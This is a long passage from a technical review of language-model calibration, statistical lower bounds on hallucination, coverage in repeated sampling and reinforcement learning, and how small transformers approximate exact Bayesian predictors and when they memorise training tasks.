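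Sources disagree about whether instruction tuning with the log loss harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* lists it among the causes of miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than a version with additional preference training. In theory, minimising the log loss favours calibration on the fine-tuning data, which may differ from the test questions, and this could explain the disagreement.

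Some researchers try to restore calibration by changing the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a reward that combines whether a response is correct with how well its meaning agrees with the model's other responses, so that training changes the distribution of answers rather than a separate statement of confidence.

### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that base models should hallucinate even if everything in their training data is true. A model that only repeats its training texts, or always says "I don't know", never hallucinates, but it fits the distribution of text badly. The argument therefore has to rely on calibration.

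The proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In the classification task, half the test statements come from the true distribution p, which contains only valid statements, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. A language model q can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let A be the set of accepted statements. Then

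share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between q(A) and p(A), the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to A.

Twice the misclassification rate is the fraction of E that the classifier accepts plus the probability under p of the statements it rejects. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the first part is at most the total probability that the model gives to accepted errors. The second part is 1 − p(A), which is at most 1 − q(A) + δ. Here, 1 − q(A) is the total probability that the model gives to rejected errors and rejected valid statements, and the rejected valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E|. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

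The term δ is a form of miscalibration. Suppose a developer multiplies the probabilities of all statements in A by a common factor and rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor is q(A) − p(A). If this adjustment cannot lower the model's loss, δ = 0.

Suppose 1,000 people have random birthdays, and each person is equally likely to be the subject of a statement. The training data include the birthdays of 800 of them. A model learns these and spreads the remaining 20 per cent of its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people. Used as a classifier, it accepts the 800 known facts and rejects everything else, so it misclassifies 10 per cent of the test statements. There are 364 possible errors for each valid statement, and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.1 − 1/364 = 0.197, and the model's actual error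 rate is 0.2 × 364/365 = 0.199.

### Facts that appear once

In practice, nobody knows how much probability belongs to facts missing from the training data. Alan Turing's estimator for this missing mass is the share of training examples that appear exactly once. This share is exactly the chance that a randomly chosen training example appears nowhere else in the data, and a new example has nearly the same chance of being missing from the data.

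Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the estimator to bound the hallucination rate for facts without a learnable pattern. Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If N is the number of training examples, s the share of them whose question is answered only once in the data, and m the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with probability at least 99 per cent

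error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated base model should be wrong on about 20 per cent of birthday questions, given enough data. With a million examples, the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7 per cent, and with 100 million it is 18 per cent. The share of facts that appear once only indicates how many others are missing from the data, so the model may still be right about the ones that appear once.

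In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucinations rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once, as predicted. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, but it also increased the model's KL divergence from the data. The drop in hallucinations supports the claim that calibration contributes to these errors.

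### How far the argument reaches

The result does not mean that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is not calibrated to ordinary text. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) discusses a different framework, in which an algorithm sees examples of a language and must generate valid strings but need not match their probabilities. For any countable collection of languages, there is an algorithm that makes only finitely many errors. The argument by Kalai and colleagues therefore depends on the requirement to match a distribution.

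*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) challenges a separate argument based on the limits of computation. It proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. This result is compatible with the bound above, because the share of facts seen only once can fall as the data grow, at a rate that depends on how many rare facts people write about.

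The theorem about rare facts assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts such facts with spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn from other examples. Poor models can also fail where there is a pattern. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot use the earlier words that determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time if both are equally common.

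The ideal base model gives "I don't know" the same probability that it has in the training corpus. Most text about birthdays gives the date, so the model hallucinates dates when asked about obscure people's birthdays.

δ is the weakest part of the case for applying the theorem to large models, because the GPT-4 measurements concern the probabilities of four answer letters, whereas δ concerns the probabilities of complete statements at one threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that an auditor could estimate δ by comparing how many training texts and how many generated texts have probabilities above the threshold.

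Post-training could teach models to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess had a higher expected score than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, likewise attributes hallucinations to both pretraining and accuracy-based tests. The 2025 paper proposes telling models the penalty for errors in advance. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, answering is worthwhile only above 90 per cent confidence.

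### Coverage

Many applications let a model try a problem several times and keep an answer that passes a check. Success then depends on whether good answers have enough probability to turn up among the samples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability that p(x) / q(x) ≥ N, for x drawn from p

The coverage profile is the chance that the model gives a data sample x a probability q(x) that is at most 1/N of its true probability p(x), so lower values are better. The KL divergence is the average of log [p(x) / q(x)] over data samples, whereas the coverage profile measures how often this logarithm is at least log N.

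If the model gives correct answers a total probability of 1/N, then N ln(1/ε) tries all fail with probability at most ε. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that if a model has a low Cov_N relative to a good reference model, a modest multiple of N tries is enough to succeed nearly as often as the reference. Conversely, for some task, the success rate with N tries is lower than the reference's by at least half of Cov_2N. For pretraining, they use the data distribution as the reference, so the guarantee is useful only if good answers are common enough in the data.

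A small KL divergence implies good coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL(p‖q) / ln(N/e)

with the divergence in nats and N above e. The proof writes the divergence as the average over q of f(u) = u ln u − u + 1, where u = p(x)/q(x). This function is never negative, so the samples with u ≥ N alone cannot contribute more than the whole divergence. Each of them contributes its true probability times f(u)/u, which is at least ln N − 1.

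The bound is nearly exact in some cases. If an event has probability 0.1 and the model gives it 0.001, Cov₁₀₀ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.102.

### Token-level and sequence-level divergence

The coverage bound uses the divergence over the whole sequence. Suppose a model has a divergence of 0.01 nats per token. Over 100 tokens this adds up to 1 nat, and the bound guarantees a Cov_N of at most 0.1 once N reaches about 60,000. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, and the same guarantee requires an N of about 10⁴⁴. A low per-token loss is therefore a poor basis for predicting success on long answers.

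Better training does not always prevent this growth. Chen and colleagues show this with a one-parameter class of models. For any method of choosing a model from the class, there is a true distribution in the class for which the divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter, where H is the sequence length and n is the number of training sequences.

However, a few samples can make the divergence large while hardly affecting coverage. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 and a developer estimates it from 1,000 observations. There is a 37 per cent chance that the event never occurs in the data, in which case maximum likelihood gives it probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite. The expected divergence is infinite for any number of observations, because there is always some chance of missing the event. Yet when the event is missing, Cov_N is only 0.001 for every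 N above 1.001, because the event is the only outcome the model fails to cover.

Chen and colleagues saw the same difference in small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. The graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, and 94 per cent of the graphs were easy. Most of the rest required a rule that the networks did not learn from the available data. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to the path length, but coverage did not depend on path length.

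### Why coverage generalises faster

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues bounds the coverage of the maximum-likelihood model directly, without going through its KL divergence. Let K(ε) be the number of representative models needed so that every model in the class has a representative whose log-probabilities are within ε of its own for every text. With probability at least 1 − β and apart from constant factors,

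Cov_N ≤ F / log N + [log K(c log N) + log(1/β)] / n

where F is the smallest value of log K(ε) / n + ε over all ε, and c is a constant. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second uses only a coarse division of the class, in which models count as similar even if their probabilities differ by a power of N. Neither term contains the sequence length explicitly, although the number of representatives can depend on it.

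The proof uses the fact that if a model gives a training text at most 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that text is at least log N below that of the true distribution. The maximum-likelihood model has at least as high a total likelihood as the true distribution, so it must make up these losses on other texts. Chance limits such gains to about F per text, so at most about F / log N of the training texts can be uncovered. The second term in the theorem allows for the difference between this share and the share in new data.

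The Hellinger guarantee described earlier also implies a coverage bound that avoids the largest penalties, but that bound stays near F no matter how large N is. Chen and colleagues prove that both terms of their own bound are necessary for some classes.

This theorem concerns the model with the lowest training loss. The paper also studies stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, in a simplified model with fixed features and a softmax output. The trained model's coverage can worsen in proportion to sequence length, because the gradients are much larger for some prompts than for others. Normalising the gradients limits the size of each step and removes this dependence on length.

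### When loss improves and coverage worsens

The theorem assumes that the model class is realisable. An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows what can happen when a network cannot fit all the data. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data included only one of them. That path followed one rule in 90 per cent of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10 per cent. It was possible to work out from the graph which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the network to learn.

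The researchers first trained a transformer on a broader mix of graphs, then fine-tuned it on this one. The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first and then worsened, as the network concentrated on the more common rule. With few tries, the KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well, but with many, coverage was the better predictor.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model has narrowed the choice to the two paths the rules select but cannot determine which rule applies.

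| Probability of the common rule's path and the rare rule's path | Log loss in bits | Cov₅ | Success in 1 try | Success in 5 tries | Success in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% | 96.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 82% | 94.1% | 98.8% |

The second model has the lowest loss possible without knowing the rule, and it does better on a single try. With five or more tries, the first model does better because it gives the rare path a reasonable chance. Chen and colleagues designed the task to produce this conflict, so the experiment does not show how often it occurs in pretraining.

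If no model in the class matches the data distribution, maximum likelihood can select a model with poor coverage even when another model in the class covers everything. Chen and colleagues prove a better result for convex classes, in which averaging the parameters of two models produces a model that gives every text at least the average of their two probabilities. In these classes, the coverage of the maximum-likelihood model is close to that of the KL projection, apart from terms that shrink with more data. Neural networks do not generally meet the convexity condition.

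A developer can also select for coverage directly. For each candidate model, they count the validation texts to which a rival candidate gives at least N times as much probability, repeat this for every rival, and choose the candidate whose highest count is lowest. This tournament doesn't require knowing the true probabilities or assuming that the model class contains the true distribution. Its guarantee is somewhat loose, because it bounds the chosen model's coverage at a larger N than the one used to measure the best candidate's. In the graph experiment, the tournament selected training checkpoints that were more likely to succeed within many tries than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

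### From repeated sampling to reinforcement learning

Coverage also matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers that the model produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by rewarding Qwen models for producing a particular quotation. A model first fine-tuned on the quotation learned to produce it quickly, but the unmodified base model never did.

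A model that starts with good coverage may lose it during further training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that repeated sampling always uses the base model, whereas reinforcement learning samples from a model that changes during training and may lose coverage. Fine-tuning with the log loss can also reduce coverage. *TailSFT* (2026) found settings in which ordinary fine-tuning lost more coverage than it gained on problems that the base model could already solve in some of its tries. In those settings, training less on responses whose probability had already risen preserved or improved coverage.

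## Small networks compared with exact Bayesian predictors

Researchers who choose the sources and the prior can often calculate the ideal forecast, the posterior predictive, after every prefix. They can then measure how closely a trained network matches it on new sequences from the training mixture.

For a network trained with the log loss, the natural measure is its extra loss over the exact Bayesian predictor. This gap combines approximation and optimisation error. Estimation error is usually small, because a program can draw new sequences for every training step. Some of the studies use other measures, which can miss certain errors.

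### Functions drawn from a Gaussian process

In 2021, Müller and colleagues designed prior-data fitted networks, which predict a number or label from labelled examples. Each training item is a whole data set, made by a program that draws a function from the prior, evaluates it at random points and hides some of the values. The network receives the other values and learns to predict the hidden ones by minimising the log loss. After training, it can make predictions for a new data set in a single pass. The network is a transformer without position information, so the order of the examples has no effect. To predict a continuous quantity, it assigns probabilities to bins that are equally likely under the prior.

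Their main test used a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel κ(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two points. If the observations have noise of variance σ², the exact forecast for a new point x is a Gaussian with

mean = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here y lists the observed values, G contains the covariances among the observed points, k contains their covariances with x, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the only observation has value 2 and its covariance with the new point is 0.8. If κ(x, x) = 1 everywhere and σ² = 0.25, the forecast has mean 0.8 × 2 / 1.25 = 1.28 and variance 1.25 − 0.8² / 1.25 = 0.74.

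With a fixed kernel, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. Its log loss was very close to the exact predictor's on data sets of up to 2,000 examples, and more training brought it closer.

When the kernel's settings also have a prior, the exact forecast has no formula. The log loss can still rank approximations by how close they are to the exact forecast, but it doesn't show how close any of them is. The network had a lower loss than two standard methods, one that fits a single best setting and one that samples many settings, and was at least 200 times faster than either.

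### Mixtures of function families

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, tested whether a network can also handle uncertainty about the type of function. They trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless linear functions of ten inputs. The first coefficient was 3 in half the training sequences and −3 in the other half, and the remaining coefficients came from a standard Gaussian. They trained it with squared error, so the ideal output is the posterior mean, and the experiment does not test the rest of the forecast distribution.

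The exact posterior mean averages the predictions for the two families, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Before any examples, the weights are equal and the implied first coefficient is 0. Suppose the first example has a first input of 1, the squares of its other inputs add up to 9, and the output is 3. The output has mean 3 under one family and −3 under the other, with variance 9 under both, so the odds favour the first family by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. The implied first coefficient rises to 2.3. A predictor that used only the more likely family would use 3.

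The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the exact mixture, however many examples it was given. Panwar and colleagues also recovered the coefficients implied by its predictions, which were nearly identical to the exact ones. They conclude that a network need not identify the task before solving it, because Bayesian averaging does both at once.

A further experiment used functions built from waves of different frequencies. When several functions fitted the examples, the network favoured low-frequency ones if low frequencies were more common in training, but not if all frequencies were equally common. In this setting, any preference for simple functions came from the training data and not from the architecture.

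Later work found similar matches in other problems. In *Universal priors* (2026), each training data set came from one of 2, 5 or 10 priors, and the network's distance from the exact Bayesian estimator was small compared with that estimator's regret. However, *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a transformer had more difficulty matching the exact predictor for regression when the inputs had more dimensions or the prior had more components.

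### Variable-order sources and random programs

In text, unlike in these regression problems, each symbol can depend on the symbols before it. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on binary sequences in which a random tree determines how many preceding symbols are relevant in each context. For example, if the last symbol is 1, it alone may determine the probabilities for the next symbol, but if it is 0, the two symbols before it may also matter. The context tree weighting algorithm calculates the exact Bayesian forecast by averaging over all possible trees.

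The study trained five architectures, each at three sizes, on sequences of 256 symbols. On 6,000 new sequences of the same length, the largest transformer matched the exact predictor's total regret, and the largest LSTM came close. Smaller versions of every architecture had higher regret. Simple recurrent networks and networks with an added memory tape did worst, although the tape was meant to help.

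The same study trained networks on the output of random computer programs, as a step towards Solomonoff's prior over all programs. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. No exact predictor was available, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on the exact predictor's total loss. This limit is log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the prior probability of a program that prints the sequence. All the networks had a loss below this kind of limit. The limit is loose because many other programs can print the same output, so the networks could have been far from the ideal predictor.

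### Models for tables

Prior-data fitted networks are now a practical way to predict one column of a table from the others. The best-known is TabPFN, from Prior Labs. Its developers train it mainly on artificial tables produced by random networks of cause and effect. The first version accepted up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September 2026 version has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns.

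According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), TabPFN version 2 was the first such model to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on common benchmarks, where those trees had been the standard method for decades. Version 3.5 ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. On another benchmark, tuned conventional networks still did better on very large tables and on tables where the test rows came from a later period or a different group than the training rows. Users apply the model without retraining it, as *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) did for explosives and similar materials.

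The tables in these benchmarks are real and did not come from the artificial prior. A high rank therefore shows that the prior is useful and that the network approximates the prior's forecasts well enough, but it does not measure the gap between the network and an exact predictor. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the prior matters by comparing TabPFN version 2.5 with Gaussian processes on known mathematical functions. With 400 examples of one function of ten inputs, the Gaussian process had an error of 0.7 per cent of the output's standard deviation, against 10 per cent for TabPFN. On another function, the error was 34 per cent for the Gaussian process and 10.5 per cent for TabPFN.

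### Tasks too large to memorise

Agarwal and colleagues used four of the "Bayesian wind tunnels" described in the first section, in which memorising the training data does not help.

- In the mapping task, the network predicts each symbol's partner under a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols. The exact forecast gives equal probability to every unused partner. Its entropy is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits at the start and 1 bit when two partners remain.
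- In the hidden-state task, the source is a hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence has new transition and emission probabilities, which a ten-token header encodes.
- In the regression task, the network receives six noisy examples of a linear function with three coefficients.
- In the recall task, the network receives 16 pairs of symbols and must give the partner of a symbol that appears again later.

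At each time step, the exact predictor for the hidden-state task first accounts for a possible change of state, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the observed colour. Suppose there are two states, A and B, the source stays in its state with probability 0.9, and red appears with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. If the probability of A is now 0.8, accounting for a possible change lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If red then appears, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.92.

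Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with three other architectures. An LSTM compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory state. Mamba also uses a fixed-size memory, but the current input has more control over what the memory keeps. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) receives the whole prefix as one long list and has neither memory nor attention. For the mapping and hidden-state tasks, the table gives the average absolute difference between the entropy of the network's forecast and the entropy of the exact Bayesian forecast.

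| Architecture | Mapping, error in bits | Hidden state, error in bits | Recall, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

In the regression task, the transformer's divergence from the exact forecast was 0.034 nats, against 0.22 for an MLP of similar size.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating beliefs about something that changes, and retrieving an earlier item by its content. They argue that transformers have all three, Mamba has trouble with retrieval, and LSTMs can only accumulate evidence. This is plausible, but the evidence for each ability comes mainly from one task, and the results reflect one training procedure. In the experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues, an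 LSTM was near-optimal, which shows that LSTMs can do well on other sources that depend on the past in complicated ways.

The ranking of Mamba above the transformer on hidden states is especially uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues report an error of 0.000075 bits for another transformer on this task, about 650 times smaller than the transformer's error in the table. Size cannot explain the difference, because they give the two transformers' sizes as 2.7 and 2.68 million parameters, although they call the one in the table smaller.

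Equal entropy also does not guarantee equal forecasts. When two partners remain unused in the mapping task, a network that split its probability evenly between two used partners would have the correct entropy of 1 bit but an infinite log loss. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions. In the mapping task, the KL divergence was 0.0008 nats for symbols that had not appeared before. For hidden states, they report a divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018. These two figures are incompatible, because a divergence of 0.00011 nats limits the distance to at most 0.0074. Even a distance of 0.018 would be a close match, since the probabilities of any event would differ by less than two percentage points on average.

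### Evidence from inside the networks

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for signs of Bayesian updating inside the networks. An attention layer computes a list of numbers, called a query, for the current position and compares it with a key for each earlier position. It then averages the values stored at those positions, giving more weight to positions whose keys resemble the query.

In the mapping task, removing any one layer of the transformer increased the entropy error more than tenfold, and one attention component in the first layer was particularly important. In deeper layers, the queries increasingly matched the keys of the remaining possibilities. Late in training, the attention outputs spread out along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the exact forecast. The attention pattern hardly changed during this period, but the forecasts improved, mostly near the end of the sequence.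 This suggests that the network first learned which positions to attend to and later learned to represent uncertainty precisely.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the keys in the first layer were nearly at right angles, which would keep the symbols separate. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, against 0.082 for the random vectors they used for comparison. But independent random directions in 192 dimensions have an expected absolute cosine of only about 0.058, so the keys were barely more separate than chance would make them.

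A network that only counted pairs could also produce the curve ordered by entropy, because in the mapping task the entropy for a new symbol depends only on how many pairs have appeared. The hidden-state task is a better test because its entropy rises and falls depending on which symbols appear. Mamba's final layer formed five clusters, one for each most likely hidden state. A linear formula applied to that layer explained 40 per cent of the variation in entropy, compared with 0.4 per cent for the LSTM, which failed the task. Relabelling the hidden states left the transformer's errors almost unchanged, as expected, because the labels do not affect the forecasts.

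These findings show that networks that forecast well contain information about the posterior. A stronger test would change the encoded belief and check whether the forecast changed accordingly.

### How attention layers could compute a forecast

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, prove that a transformer can produce the exact Gaussian process forecast to any desired accuracy. The difficult part of the formula is (G + σ²I)⁻¹, which amounts to solving a system of equations. Their transformer solves it gradually, with each attention layer carrying out one correction:

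new estimate at x = (1 − ησ²) × old estimate at x + η Σᵢ κ(xᵢ, x) × (yᵢ − old estimate at xᵢ)

where η is the step size. In the earlier example with one observation, the exact mean was 1.28. Starting from zero with η = 0.4, the estimates are 0.64, 0.96, 1.12 and 1.20, so the error halves with each layer. The same procedure with k in place of y gives the variance. A small network at the end converts the mean and variance into probabilities for bins.

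Apart from a constant factor, the total variation distance between the transformer's forecast and the exact one is at most

e^(−(1 − ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε

L is the number of attention layers, C is the number of bins, δ is the error of the final conversion, and ε is the probability that the value falls outside all the bins. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the corrections converge.

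The theorem assumes a known kernel and noise variance, and attention weights that follow the same kernel as the prior. It shows that suitable weights exist, but Kang and colleagues say it is an open problem whether ordinary training finds them. They trained networks with the theorem's zero weights held fixed and the other weights free to change. The forecasts became more accurate with more layers and more bins, as predicted. Because the fixed zeros guided the networks towards this solution, the experiments are only weak evidence about what an unrestricted transformer learns.

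The construction also helps explain why transformers normalise attention weights to add up to 1. If the single observation in the example appeared ten times, the largest step size that converges would fall from 1.6 to about 0.2, and the step of 0.4 would make the estimates diverge. Normalisation allows one step size to work for data sets of different sizes. In networks trained on 64 to 128 examples, normalisation also kept forecasts stable when the number of examples was outside that range. Convergence still slows with more examples, and for a common kernel the proof uses a number of layers proportional to the number of examples. Kang and colleagues do not claim that practical models need so many, and TabPFN-3 accepts a million rows with at most 24 layers.

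### The same forecast without a posterior

A network can match the exact forecast without representing a posterior over sources. In the mapping task, it is enough to list the unused partners and give them equal probability. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives another example. If the transition probabilities of a Markov chain have a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice that includes the uniform prior, the exact forecast only requires counting. Suppose a chain has three symbols, *a*, *b* and *c*, and *a* has been followed by *b* four times, by *a* once and by *c* never. Under a uniform prior, the exact forecast adds 1 to each count, as in Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 5/8 for *b*, 2/8 for *a* and 1/8 for *c*. A network that adds 1 to its counts would make the same forecasts as one that weighs every possible set of transition probabilities, so the two could not be distinguished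 by their forecasts.

Müller and colleagues say that their method predicts without forming the posterior. Users who want a posterior over some unknown quantity need a further step. *TabMGP* (2025) obtains one from TabPFN's forecasts alone. Methods of this kind use the forecasts to simulate many possible continuations of the data, and calculate the quantity from each. For the coin with a uniform prior on its bias, the share of heads in very long continuations follows the exact posterior on the bias. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks to sample from the posterior directly. The samples were similar in quality to those from standard methods.

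The second limit is scale. The wind-tunnel networks had about 3 to 5 million parameters and alphabets of 5 or 20 symbols in the tasks measured in bits. The posterior over hidden states has only five probabilities, and the header supplies the source's other properties. Dalal and colleagues later added uncertainty about the family of rules. Feder and Urbanke used sources with up to 64 symbols, and their largest models had gaps below 0.01 bits per token on these sources. Large language models have far bigger vocabularies, and the sources of natural text are unknown. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether large language models contain the internal patterns they found in small networks.

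## Small networks with few training sources or shifted data

In most of the experiments above, every training sequence came from a newly drawn source. If the sources come from a fixed list, a network could learn either of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor uses the list as its prior and has the lowest possible training loss. The generalising predictor uses the wider distribution the researchers drew the list from, so it also works for sources that never appeared in training.

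Suppose researchers draw two coin biases from a uniform prior, get 0.2 and 0.8, and generate all the training sequences with those two coins. The memorising predictor then has a prior containing only those coins, while the generalising predictor has the uniform prior. On the two training coins, the memorising predictor's total loss over 256 predictions is only about 2.3 bits lower, as Feder and Urbanke found for both the exact predictors and their networks. On any other coin, the memorising predictor's regret can grow with every flip, as it does for any source with zero prior weight.

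### A threshold in the number of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which predictor a transformer learns. Each task was a linear function of eight inputs, with coefficients drawn from a standard Gaussian. They drew a list of M tasks, then trained the network on sequences of up to 16 noisy examples, each sequence from one task on the list. Every sequence had new inputs and noise, so the network could memorise tasks but not sequences. They trained with squared error, for which both ideal predictors have exact formulas. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero.

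With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorising predictor. It was nearly optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but its loss on the training tasks was higher than the minimum possible.

Insufficient training could explain this, so Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences while keeping the list of tasks fixed. With lists of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, more training moved the network towards the memorising predictor, as expected. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training instead moved it closer to ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, the network saw about 3,900 sequences per task even in the shortest of these runs. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training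 it four times as long did not change that threshold.

At the threshold, memorising would still have given a lower expected log loss than generalising. The generalising predictor's expected regret over 16 examples is about 22 bits in this set-up. The memorising predictor's regret is at most log₂ M bits for M tasks, or 15 bits for 32,768 tasks, so its expected loss would be at least 7 bits lower per sequence. This guaranteed advantage disappears only at about four million tasks.

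Raventós and colleagues also tested a memorising predictor whose prior had a small Gaussian cloud around each task on its list. The network did better on new tasks even when they chose the cloud width that worked best on those tasks, so it was not simply blurring the tasks on the list. When they raised the number of inputs from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible coefficients grows exponentially.

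The paper calls the network's behaviour past the threshold non-Bayesian because it does not follow the posterior for the actual training distribution. The behaviour is still close to Bayesian prediction with a different prior. The result contradicts the assumption that training reaches the lowest loss, but not reaching it is an advantage for anyone who wants to use the network on new tasks.

### Generalisation that fades

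Near the threshold, a network can learn the generalising predictor and later lose it. Panwar and colleagues had briefly noted this effect, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied it in detail by training two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a similar regression problem. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorising predictor. With very few tasks, the networks learned the memorising predictor without first approaching ridge regression, and with 362 or more they learned ridge regression and kept it. This threshold is far below the one Raventós and colleagues found, so the threshold depends on the network and training as well as the problem.

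*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows a related pattern in a simplified model. The training loss always falls, but the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

To explain the two stages, Carroll and colleagues borrow a formula for Bayesian inference over a network's weights. Compare a simple solution, such as ridge regression, with a complex one that has a lower loss. After n training samples, the posterior log odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

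(λ_complex − λ_simple) × ln n − (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex) × n

Here ℓ is the average loss in nats and λ is the local learning coefficient, roughly the number of parameters that a solution effectively uses. The complexity term grows with the logarithm of n and the loss term with n, so the simpler solution is favoured when n is small and the more accurate one once n is large enough. If the two solutions differ by 50 in λ and by 0.01 nats in loss, the switch happens at about 55,000 samples. If the loss difference is 0.005 nats, it happens at about 117,000.

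Adding tasks to the list shrinks the difference in loss and makes memorising more complex, and both changes delay the switch. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for their trained networks. As predicted, λ for memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed λ for ridge regression at about the number where the temporary generalisation appeared. Above 32 tasks, λ for memorising networks stopped rising, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that the networks trained on more than 32 tasks had only partly learned the memorising predictor.

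### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses the same trade-off to predict what a network will output. It models the network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors. Each predictor's weight is its posterior probability, which depends on its complexity and on how well it fits the training data seen so far. The model has three free parameters and requires no access to the network's weights.

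They tested it on linear regression, a classification problem, and an urn task, where the network estimates the proportions of different balls from a series of draws. They fitted the model's parameters on some combinations of training time and number of tasks, and it then predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including on combinations left out of the fit. It also predicted that the time before a network starts to memorise grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and their experiments showed this too. The good fit supports the trade-off as a description, but because the model assumes the preference for simple solutions, the fit does not establish that gradient descent carries out Bayesian inference over strategies.

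Such a trade-off implies that networks should eventually memorise any finite list, since memorising gives a lower loss. Yet networks past the threshold showed no sign of switching to memorisation. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons, and leave the question open.

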